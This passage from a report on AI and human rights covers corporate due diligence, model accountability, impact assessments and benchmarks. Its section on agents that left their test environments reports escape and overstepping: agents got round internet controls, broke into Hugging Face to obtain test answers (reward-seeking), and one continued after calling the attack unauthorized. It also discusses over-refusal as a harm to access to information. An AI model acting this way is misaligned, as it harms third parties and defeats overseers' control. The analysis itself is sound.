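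Leaving also achieved less than it might have. According to the *Guardian*, Unit 8200 moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. In November Microsoft said it would strengthen the human rights checks it makes before signing sensitive contracts and gave employees a new way to report concerns about how customers use its technology. The stronger checks are probably the more useful change, because a company has the most leverage before it signs a contract.

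### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began over terms already in force. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for military work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

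In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that Claude could not reliably carry out autonomous killing, and that the law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk" or consider using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

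Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost during the changeover, so that troops would not lose them during combat operations. The offer fits the UNGPs' expectation that a company consider how leaving would affect people, though it covered the people using the model and not those it might be used against.

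Two courts have since reached different results under different statutes. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and denied the company a fair process. She also found the designation unlawful under the statute in her case, but noted that the Pentagon could choose another vendor. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, over one judge's dissent. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority thought balancing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job.

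On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's argument as a warning that companies risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

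The Pentagon has meanwhile stopped using Claude, as the BBC reported on 5 October, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). The article adds that the Pentagon missed its end-of-August target because so many systems contained the model. Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of the defence contractor Palantir, said the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir sells the Pentagon a system that had included Claude, so Sankar was well placed to know but also had reason to reassure his customer.

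### Whether due diligence lay behind Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's two limits were in its military terms before the dispute, and Amodei defended them in private emails from December 2025, so publicity does not explain them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with him, accused the company of using the talks for public relations. Anthropic markets itself on safety, so it does benefit from being seen to refuse. It also took a financial risk of uncertain size. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) cites information suggesting that losing government-related business might not affect the company much.

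The company's reasons overlap with human rights due diligence but fall short of it. In its complaint, which *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation* reproduces in part, Anthropic said that it had never tested Claude for either use and was not confident that the model would work safely in autonomous warfare. Asking how likely a product is to fail, and with what consequences, is part of due diligence. But the surveillance limit protected only Americans. Under the UNGPs, a company's responsibility extends to everyone its product may harm, including people of other nationalities, who have as strong an interest in private phone calls as Americans do.

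Anthropic also could not see how the military used the model, so it could not check that the Pentagon kept to the limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called them "a purely contractual limit" because the company had no technical way to enforce them either. Software on the military version of Claude scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. It could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a newspaper, as Microsoft did.

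Anthropic could therefore only refuse to sign, which gave it little leverage because the Pentagon had other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that the other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. On 9 January, Hegseth had ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". Procurement demands can thus lower standards for a whole industry, although the UN Working Group recommends them as a way to raise standards. AI companies could have resisted more effectively together, but an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer might have broken competition law. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court.

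### When the customer's own law allows or demands the use

Hegseth objected that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations, and that the president and the American people should make those decisions, not "unelected tech executives". Ruggie also worried about companies taking over the work of elected governments. But declining to supply a product for one purpose is different from directing military operations, and the Pentagon could and did buy from someone else. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company for permission whenever they needed an exception to one of its limits. The objection has more force against that arrangement, because a phone call during an operation would give the company a say in the operation itself, whereas with a fixed limit the military knows in advance what it is buying.

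An "all lawful uses" clause also lets the customer's law decide what is acceptable. Under the UNGPs, a company's responsibility goes beyond national law, so it may need to refuse to support a lawful use. This matters most where the law is permissive. American law protects foreigners abroad from surveillance far less than it protects Americans, so a clause tied to American law would do little for them. If the law allows a use but doesn't require it, the company can refuse without legal conflict, though it may lose the contract.

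A law that compels the company to help, as the Defense Production Act might have done, creates a real conflict between obeying the law and respecting human rights. No court has decided whether the government could use that Act to remove limits from an AI model. Under Guiding Principle 23, companies should obey the applicable law and look for ways to honour human rights principles when the two conflict. If they cannot do both fully, they should respect human rights as far as circumstances permit and be able to show how. The OECD asks companies to make their human rights commitment clear and negotiate over it before deployment, press governments to meet their own obligations, and avoid helping to criminalise human rights defenders or repress peaceful protest. It also asks them to consider staying out of, or leaving, places where they cannot respect human rights.

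A developer that receives a demand for a dissident's chat history can ask for the demand in writing, challenge it in court, interpret it as narrowly as its wording allows, and tell the user if the law permits. These steps help little where the courts obey the government. Neither the UNGPs nor the OECD Guidelines call for a company to break the law, so the developer can then refuse completely only by stopping operations in the country.

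Leaving can make matters worse, as Telenor found in Myanmar. The Norwegian mobile operator had about 18 million customers there when the army seized power in February 2021. Telenor at first published the orders it received to block parts of the network, but within two weeks it said it could no longer publish them. It later said the authorities were pressing it to activate call-interception equipment. In July it agreed to sell the business to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment firm. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, complained to Norway's National Contact Point on behalf of 474 civil society groups in Myanmar, arguing that the sale would put customers' records within the army's reach. Telenor replied that deleting the records would break local law and endanger its staff. The sale went through in March 2022, and a local company with reported links to the military became the majority owner.

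Telenor avoided operating the interception equipment itself, but its customers were still surveilled. It might have protected them better by holding fewer records before the coup, because a company cannot hand over data it never kept. Likewise, a developer that stores chatbot conversations should decide how long to keep them, and in which countries, assuming that a government it trusts today may be replaced by one it does not trust.

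## Whether a model can bear duties, and who answers for its behavior

A company can press a business partner to stop a harm by threatening to end their contract, but a developer has no such contract with its own model. In 2026, several models did things that no customer, user or employee had wanted. People are often willing to blame the model itself in such cases. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites evidence from Noh that lay people assign responsibility to both the humans and the AI systems involved. Human rights law could in principle also place duties on the model.

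### What a duty-bearer needs

International law holds individuals, as well as states and companies, to human rights standards. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) points out that individuals answer for some crimes under the statute of the International Criminal Court. A duty-bearer also need not be human, since courts fine companies and order them to pay damages even though a company has no mind apart from the people who run it. The fact that a model isn't a person is therefore not enough to show that it can't bear duties.

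A better test is whether a model can do what a duty-bearer has to do. A duty-bearer must be able to understand a reason, such as that reading a stranger's medical records would wrong her, and act on it. Other people must be able to make it answer for what it did, and it must be able to repair any harm it causes.

A company grasps reasons through its staff and procedures. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that a company with settled ways of forming judgements can be responsible as a group. Models meet the requirement of grasping reasons in part. They can explain why privacy matters and apply the explanation to a new case, but they act on it inconsistently. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes one model that worked out it was attacking a real company's systems and stopped, and another that worked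 out the same thing and carried on. Philosophers disagree about whether producing the right words amounts to grasping a reason, and such inconsistent behaviour does not strongly support either side.

Models are harder to hold to account than companies. Someone with a complaint against a company can serve papers on it and question its directors, and the company will usually still exist when the court rules. Nobody has settled what the defendant would be in a case against a model. It might be the file of weights, one running copy, or thousands of copies working together, and the developer could retrain or retire the file before the hearing. A fine gives a company a reason to change because its owners lose money, but it is unclear what a model would lose. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI quarantined the weights of one of its models after it broke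 into another company's systems, which protected other people in the same way as taking a faulty lift out of service.

Current models clearly cannot meet a duty to repair harm. A model owns nothing, so it cannot pay compensation. It can write an apology, but it cannot guarantee that it will behave differently, because the developer decides how to train it next.

### Legal personality for AI

A *legal person* can hold rights and duties in its own name. Legislatures can give this status to things without minds. New Zealand gave it to the Whanganui River in 2017, with human guardians to act for the river. The same year, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea. The Commission never proposed such a status, and in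 2020 Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

No country is known to have made an AI model a legal person. Some American states have ruled it out, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Courts have refused to recognise AI systems as inventors in Britain and as authors in the United States, but those rulings interpret patent and copyright statutes and would not stop a legislature from creating a new legal status.

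A company might want its software treated as a separate legal person so that it can avoid liability for what the software does. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. When he claimed the discount, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$800. Under a California law in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though it can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

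The best argument for giving models legal personality is that victims would have a single defendant, backed by compulsory insurance, and would not have to work out which company in the value chain was at fault. But a state can require insurance without making the insured thing a person, as most do for cars. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people would use robots with legal status to shield themselves from liability. A developer could put each model in its own legal shell with very little money in it, which would leave victims worse off than they are now.

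### The responsibility gap

If a model can't answer for what it does, some human or company would have to. In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that sometimes nobody can. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. They have enough control only if they can predict how it will behave.
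3. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted.
4. In those cases, neither of them is responsible.
5. The machine is not responsible either.
6. So nobody is.

Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or live with the gap.

The premise about prediction is the weakest. The owner of a dangerous dog can't predict whom it will bite or when, but can predict that it may bite somebody, and most people would hold the owner responsible. The owner needs to foresee only the kind of harm. A defender of Matthias could reply that some learning machines will do harm of a kind nobody imagined. That does happen, but this defence becomes less convincing each time a developer publishes an account of what its models did.

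*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks by themselves. In its account, it is hard to blame any one user, developer, deployer or third party for what an agent does, because none of them completely controls it. But people can be responsible without complete control. An employer doesn't completely control a delivery driver, yet still pays when the driver hits a cyclist. Other philosophers think AI creates too much responsibility, because many people usually had some part in building, approving and running the system. On that view, the difficulty is dividing responsibility among them, as with the data centres that drained one river basin.

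An employer may have to pay for harm its driver causes without deserving any blame, and a responsibility gap is most plausible when the question is who to blame. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, argues that those who believe in the gap have not shown clearly when it occurs, and that we need not be very concerned if it does. He is probably right that liability rules can give companies a reason to be careful even if nobody is to blame. But victims often also want somebody to explain what happened and accept that it was wrong, and an insurance payment does not give them that.

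*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* considers whether a person can close the gap by declaring that they take responsibility, much as a person can give consent by saying so. It proposes that people can make themselves answerable this way, even after the harm, without becoming liable to punishment. The obvious weakness is that nobody is required to make the declaration.

### Whether the UNGPs leave a gap

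Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps. There may be nobody to blame (culpability), nobody who can explain what happened to those affected (moral accountability), no official who can explain it to the public (public accountability), or nobody who sees it as their job to prevent the harm (active responsibility).

The UNGPs deal best with active responsibility. A company that skips due diligence has failed by its own omission, whatever the model does later. If a model is hard to predict, the company has a reason to test it more and contain it better. The due diligence steps of tracking and communicating address much of the two accountability gaps.

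The UNGPs also do not make a company's duty to repair harm depend entirely on fault. A company can cause an adverse impact without intending it, and the commentary warns companies not to assume that due diligence will fully absolve them of liability. So a company that runs a model itself and hurts someone has caused the harm and should repair it, even if it took every sensible precaution.

A gap remains when a careful developer hands the model to someone else. Suppose it publishes an agent's weights after thorough testing, and a man runs the agent at home to do his taxes. The agent finds his neighbour's medical letter in a shared folder and posts it online. The man didn't want this, and the UNGPs do not apply to private individuals. Because the developer took reasonable care, it is at most linked to the harm and owes no remedy. The neighbour would depend on national law, which the state must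 make adequate under its duty to protect. The UNGPs do not cover which individuals deserve blame, so they do not close the culpability gap that Matthias identified.

### AI agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than it uses for the public. The agents got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and set up an unauthorised message board. They then entered Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test and obtained some private data. The main model was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

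The test gave the agents a reason to keep going. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Some agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed the scoring system required more. Several hesitated, including one that wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but then argued for continuing because it still needed the solution.

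According to OpenAI, an internal team saw agents gain forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face reported an intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praising OpenAI's help with the investigation. Ten days later, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reported that OpenAI had found more outside services affected than it first said.

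OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of those runs, it found that a model had reached real systems, which belonged to three organisations in total. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment, had left internet access open. The models used basic techniques, and Anthropic saw no sign that any of them was pursuing a goal of its own. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs of that test, the model eventually recognised that the company was real but never stopped for that reason. By 30 July, Anthropic had contacted two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

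Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which the model is not given the right aims. That seems fair for the runs in which the model believed it was in a simulation, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which carried on after the evidence had changed. Anthropic itself thought that another model, Mythos 5, had gone further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

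### Who was responsible when nobody wanted the act

A break-in at a company does not automatically harm anyone's human rights, but it does if, for example, the intruder reads private information about identifiable people. Anthropic did not say whether the rows in the database described customers, employees or stock in a warehouse. That would be one of the first questions in human rights due diligence, because the people in the database may be the only ones with a human rights claim. The false tip that a Claude model later sent to the Philadelphia police is a more direct human rights concern, since such a tip could lead detectives to an innocent person.

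If people's privacy did suffer, both developers caused the harm. OpenAI described the incident as evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", but it chose the task, reduced the safeguards, ran the agents on its own computers and failed to act on what one of its teams had seen in May. No user or customer was involved. Hugging Face had security flaws, as almost everyone does, but they don't make OpenAI less responsible for the break-in.

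Anthropic's case is slightly harder because Irregular supplied the test environment. Irregular probably contributed to the harm, and its share depends on which company misunderstood the other. Anthropic still caused the harm, because it instructed its own model to attack and did not check that the environment was sealed. It wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That comes close to volunteering to answer for the harm, though Anthropic was writing about fixing its tests, not about who should pay.

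These incidents also show what is wrong with Matthias's premise about prediction. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs went wrong, about one in 23,500. Nobody could have predicted which runs those would be, but at that rate a company that makes 23,500 runs has a 63% chance of at least one break-in and should eventually expect one. Neither developer knew the rate beforehand, which might have been a partial excuse in the spring of 2026. After the two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler concluded that the risk was "no longer hypothetical", and no developer can now plausibly call it unforeseeable.

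The analysis would change if a customer were running the agent. Suppose a shop uses an agent for its bookkeeping, and the agent breaks into a supplier's server to find a missing invoice. The shop ran the agent in its own business, so there is a good case that it caused the harm, even though it wanted only the invoice. The developer contributed if it knew that its agents sometimes did this and neither fixed the fault nor warned the shop.

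### What the European Commission is doing

In October 2026, European Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen announced that the Commission's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that the Commission is also looking at an earlier incident, in May, in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website.

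As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company over the summer break-ins. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission could do so in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. It wants to know whether the agents reached any organisation based in the EU.

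Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. This helps OpenAI because the model mainly responsible was for internal use only. However, the Act also tells makers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks, which may come from a model's development as well as its use. The Commission has the stronger argument about the exemption's purpose, though not clearly about its wording, because exempting laboratory work makes sense when the work stays in the laboratory.

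### What developers write about human rights

Developers influence how their models behave through training, and some publish a description of the behaviour they want. OpenAI's Model Spec describes human rights as "paramount" to the company's mission and lists harms that its models should never facilitate, including torture, forced labour, persecution and mass surveillance. Under the Model Spec, models should generally present several views on contested moral questions, but should not lend credence to positions such as a defence of slavery.

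Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, is much longer than the 2023 principles that drew on the Universal Declaration, and it relies more on judgement. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh many values, including privacy, equal treatment, political freedom and access to information. It also gives users some protections that its business customers can't remove. For example, Claude should not help a company illegally discriminate against its users. Anthropic absolutely prohibits a few things, including helping with weapons that could kill large numbers of people and creating sexual images of children.

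Torture and slavery are not on that list of absolute prohibitions, although human rights law allows no exceptions to the ban on either. OpenAI's list is closer to human rights law on this point. Claude would almost certainly refuse to help with an obvious case of torture, but absolute rules exist to protect people when somebody has a persuasive argument for an exception, and a model that weighs values case by case is more vulnerable to such arguments.

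Both documents show that the developer accepts its role in shaping the model's behaviour, and they let outsiders compare what the developer wanted with what the model does.

### Three attempts to measure models against human rights

Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, turned the UNGPs' idea of severity into measurements. They pick a task in which a model could affect people's rights, measure how often it produces harmful output, how bad that output is and whom it affects, and judge whether anyone could remedy the harm. They tested this method on Donald Trump's false claim in September 2024 that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. Five models wrote headlines for 14 news articles, using 12 versions of the instructions.

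The headlines explicitly corrected the claim in 53.3% of cases, cast doubt on it in 28.2% and did neither in 18.5%. Llama 4 Maverick failed to correct it in 24.8% of its headlines and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 13.8%. But Claude's uncorrected headlines mentioned the Haitians' ethnicity 72.8% of the time, the highest rate of the five models. A newspaper that switched from Llama to Claude could therefore nearly halve its risk of an uncorrected headline, but it would still have to watch for mentions of ethnicity. All five models are now old, and the measure is rough. Raman and colleagues counted headlines as uncorrected even when they barely alluded to the claim, and their automatic method agreed with human labels about 79% of the time.

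Thais and colleagues tested whether models can reason about human rights law, using invented situations about the right to water. In one, a government spends its budget on large industrial projects and neglects an informal settlement's water supply. The model had to identify which kind of duty the government had breached, choose the applicable rule, rank several rules by relevance and authority, and propose remedies.

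Gemini 3 scored 58% overall, GPT-5 54%, Claude Opus 4.7 51% and Qwen 3.5-9B, a small open model, 34%. The three larger models picked the right rule more than 70% of the time but did worse at identifying the type of breach, scoring between 47% and 71%. None ranked the rules acceptably in more than 24% of attempts. These errors matter to anyone who relies on a model to spot human rights violations, because misidentifying the breached duty leads to the wrong remedy.

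But the pilot is small, and some of the low scores may be due to flawed questions. Three of the nine scenarios received no expert ratings, and the experts who responded approved only about 63% of the ranking questions. The scores for remedies mean very little, because the two people who rated 40 of the proposed remedies agreed on which were good enough about as often as they would have by chance.

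In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle conflicts between rights and other goals. They wrote 1,124 questions covering all 30 articles of the Universal Declaration and put them to four chatbots between November 2025 and February 2026. Two of the researchers labelled each answer by whether it upheld the relevant right.

| Label | ChatGPT 5.1 | Grok 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fanar 2 |
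|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 73.1% | 45.4% | 48.8% | 50.3% |
| Partially aligned | 15.5% | 12.5% | 15.5% | 27% |
| Misaligned | 11.2% | 42.1% | 35.8% | 10.2% |
| Refused, evaded or filtered | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |

The models seldom rejected a right openly. Their misaligned answers usually justified a violation as efficient, scientific or necessary for safety. On the 17 questions about slavery, the researchers labelled 11 of Grok's answers and 8 of Gemini's misaligned, but none of ChatGPT's. On the 33 questions about torture and cruel treatment, they labelled 16 of Grok's answers, 15 of Gemini's and 2 of ChatGPT's misaligned. The researchers suggest that training rewards balanced answers that acknowledge trade-offs, which is usually good but goes wrong when a right allows no trade-offs. This explanation is plausible, though they did not test it, and it would apply to any developer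 that trains its models mainly to weigh values.

The rates are weak evidence about everyday use because the questions were meant to be provocative. Some were instructions to simulate a system that ranks workers by output, so a misaligned answer could mean that the model followed the instructions. The same two people wrote the questions and labelled the answers, and they worked at the university that develops Fanar. When they checked a sample of each other's labels, they agreed on 82%.

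Some of the labels are also stricter than human rights law. One question was whether a state should accept a death row prisoner who volunteers for medical experiments. ChatGPT answered yes, with strong safeguards against pressure, and the researchers marked this misaligned, reasoning that consent has no legal standing in such a case. But the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids medical experiments "without his free consent", so the legal issue is whether a prisoner can consent freely. The researchers also marked three models misaligned for allowing a man who repeatedly makes credible death threats to be detained under judicial review. The Universal Declaration forbids *arbitrary* detention, and deciding whether detention is arbitrary requires some weighing of reasons. The bans on slavery and torture require no such weighing, so the findings on those two articles are the most useful,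 even though they rest on only 50 questions.

### When a refusal is the harm

A model can also harm people by declining to answer. Article 19 of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek and receive information, and a refusal may leave someone without information they need about their health, their legal position or their government. In UDHRBench, Fanar refused or evaded the question, or a filter blocked its answer, one time in eight. Someone asking those questions to find out about their rights would have learned nothing from these responses, even though a safety measure might count them as caution.

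A single refusal is usually not an adverse impact, because the person can look elsewhere. It is more serious when the model is the main source available, as it might be for someone who can only reach a welfare office through its chatbot. It is also worse when the model hides the refusal, for instance by giving a vague answer that seems complete. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can seek help elsewhere.

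Defenders may need the same information as attackers. Hugging Face used a Chinese model on its own machines to respond to the July break-in, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). A public chatbot's filter may be unable to distinguish a security team analysing an attack from the person carrying it out. A developer could keep the filter and give verified security teams wider access, but this would cost it some money and still leave out the small organisations that never apply.

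The law is clearest when a government orders developers to make a model withhold information. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's chatbot has declined to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Here the state restricts access to information to protect itself, which Article 19 does not allow, and the developer contributes by building the restriction into the model. A company that cannot lawfully refuse such an order at home can still leave the restriction out of the versions it offers abroad.

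## Impact assessments: who must look for harm, and what they have found

Benchmarks can show that a model sometimes defends slavery or avoids certain questions, but not whom its answers will hurt. A *human rights impact assessment* is a structured study of whose rights an activity may harm, how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. Companies mostly assess individual products, but the method also works for a purchase, a business strategy or a whole industry.

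### How an assessment works

The assessors first decide what to study. For a hiring tool, they could look only at the software, or also at the recruiters who read its scores and the workers who labelled its training data. They rarely find harm outside the scope they choose. Microsoft's first review of its work for the Israeli military, for example, covered targeting and missed the mass storage of phone calls.

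They then identify the people the activity may affect, including those who never use the product. BSR looks for people disadvantaged by the law, by social prejudice, or by circumstances such as poverty. It also looks for "hidden groups" who may avoid speaking up, such as undocumented migrants. For a hiring tool, a hidden group might include applicants who took time off for a mental illness and don't want an employer to know.

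Next, the assessors compare the activity with the full list of recognised rights. Without the list, a software team would probably think of privacy and discrimination but might overlook the right to work, the rights of disabled people and the rights of the labellers. The assessors then rank the harms they have found and work out whether the company would cause, contribute to or be linked to each one.

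### Ranking three harms

The OECD's 2026 guidance gives examples of AI harms notable for their scale, scope, irremediability or likelihood, but does not rank them against each other. Suppose a company runs a public chatbot, sells a welfare tool built on the same model, and faces three of these harms. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Harm | Scale (how grave) | Scope (how many people) | Irremediability | Likelihood |
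|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot encourages a user to self-harm | Very high | Few | Complete if the user dies | Very low in any one conversation |
| Biased recommendations lead a welfare office to cancel aid | High | Thousands of families | Partial, and worse the longer the aid stays cut | Moderate |
| The chatbot shows users violent content | Low for most adults | A fifth of all users | Low | Very high |

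Many companies score each harm's severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. If self-harm gets 5 for severity and 1 for likelihood, a welfare error 4 and 3, and violent content 2 and 5, the products are 5, 12 and 10. The company would then address self-harm last, even though it could cause deaths.

The UNGPs lead to a different order. Under Guiding Principle 24, a company that cannot address everything at once should start with the most severe harms and those that could not be remedied if it delayed. Self-harm therefore comes first, the welfare error second and the violent content third. The violent content would move up if many of the users were children.

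Multiplying likelihood by severity makes sense for financial losses, which a company can add up, insure and offset against gains. But one person's death does not matter less because a million others are slightly annoyed, and no later payment can repair it. Likelihood is also hard to estimate for a new product, and a company that wants to launch has a reason to estimate low. Even an accurate low figure can mislead. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one of every ten million conversations and holds 100 million conversations a day, it will give about ten such answers every day.

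A company that always puts severity first could spend all its time on far-fetched catastrophes. The OECD judges a harm's significance by both its severity and its likelihood. It expects a company facing one unlikely but very severe risk and one likely but milder risk to monitor both, and to be ready to respond to whichever it "considers most significant at that time". That leaves the company a lot of discretion. A better rule would use likelihood to exclude implausible harms and to order harms of similar severity, but never to put a frequent nuisance ahead of a real risk of death.

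A single overall score causes a similar problem, because an AI system that severely threatens privacy but barely affects eight other rights can look harmless on average. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out an assessment method for EU-funded research projects. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that researchers on these projects now rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numeric scores or averaging across rights.

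### Who must assess, and what the public can see

The main instruments differ mostly in whom they bind and what they make public.

| Instrument | Who should act | When | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNGP assessment | Every company, though no treaty requires it | Before a new activity or relationship, and regularly afterwards | An account of how the company addresses its impacts, not necessarily the assessment |
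| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers in the EU | Before first use, from 2 December 2027 | Summaries from most public authorities; nothing from private deployers |
| HUDERIA (Council of Europe) | Any public or private body that chooses to use it | Throughout the system's life | Whatever the user decides to publish |
| Dutch human rights and algorithms assessment | Dutch public bodies, mainly as guidance | Before developing or using an algorithm | Whatever the public body decides to publish |
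| Canadian Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments that automate administrative decisions | Before the system goes live | The completed assessment |

### Article 27 of the AI Act

The EU's version is the *fundamental rights impact assessment*. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* requires one from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use high-risk AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Each organization must describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system, whom the system may affect, and what specific harm those people risk. It must also explain how humans will oversee the system and what the organization will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the national market surveillance authority.

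Private employers are missing from this list. In the earlier hiring example, an ordinary company would not have to do an assessment, but a city council using the same tool on its own applicants would. Applicants lose just as much in either case, so the difference is hard to justify except as a way to reduce paperwork for business.

Article 27 also does not require the deployer to assess whether it should use the system at all. A public body must do so anyway to justify interfering with people's rights, but a bank has no comparable duty under human rights treaties.

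The AI Office has drafted a questionnaire for the fundamental rights impact assessment with help from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, and deployers will have to use the final version. Anyone can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027, and the office is looking for deployers to try it on one of their own systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (16 November 2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* that the Catalan data protection authority has already released a free program that rates four risk indicators for each affected right. Such tools should help small public bodies that have no human rights lawyer, but they also make it easier to complete an assessment without talking to anybody.

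### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe designed HUDERIA for its AI treaty, but countries that join the treaty are free to use other methods. The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) has four elements, which a welfare office planning to score benefit claims might use.

1. **Context-based risk analysis.** The office describes the system and the people it may affect. It looks for risk factors in the area of use, in the system's design and in the way staff will use it, and then maps the possible harms. It can stop here if the risks are insignificant, or drop the system if it is incompatible with human rights.
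2. **Stakeholder engagement.** The office decides whom to consult and how. Its staff also consider how their own backgrounds limit what they can see, since few of them may ever have lived on benefits.
3. **Risk and impact assessment.** The office re-examines each harm for scale, scope, reversibility and probability. Scope includes how long the harm lasts and whether it accumulates when other agencies run similar systems on the same people.
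4. **Mitigation plan.** The office decides how to prevent or reduce each harm and, where appropriate, how people can obtain a remedy. It then reviews the assessment as circumstances change.

The first element includes what the Council of Europe calls "zero questions", such as whether existing methods would solve the problem better than AI. Article 27 has no equivalent. These questions also ask whether the system's benefits outweigh its risks. This comparison is consistent with the UNGPs' rule that companies cannot offset harm with good works, provided the office uses it only to decide whether to go ahead. If it does go ahead, it still has to address each harm, however large the benefits are.

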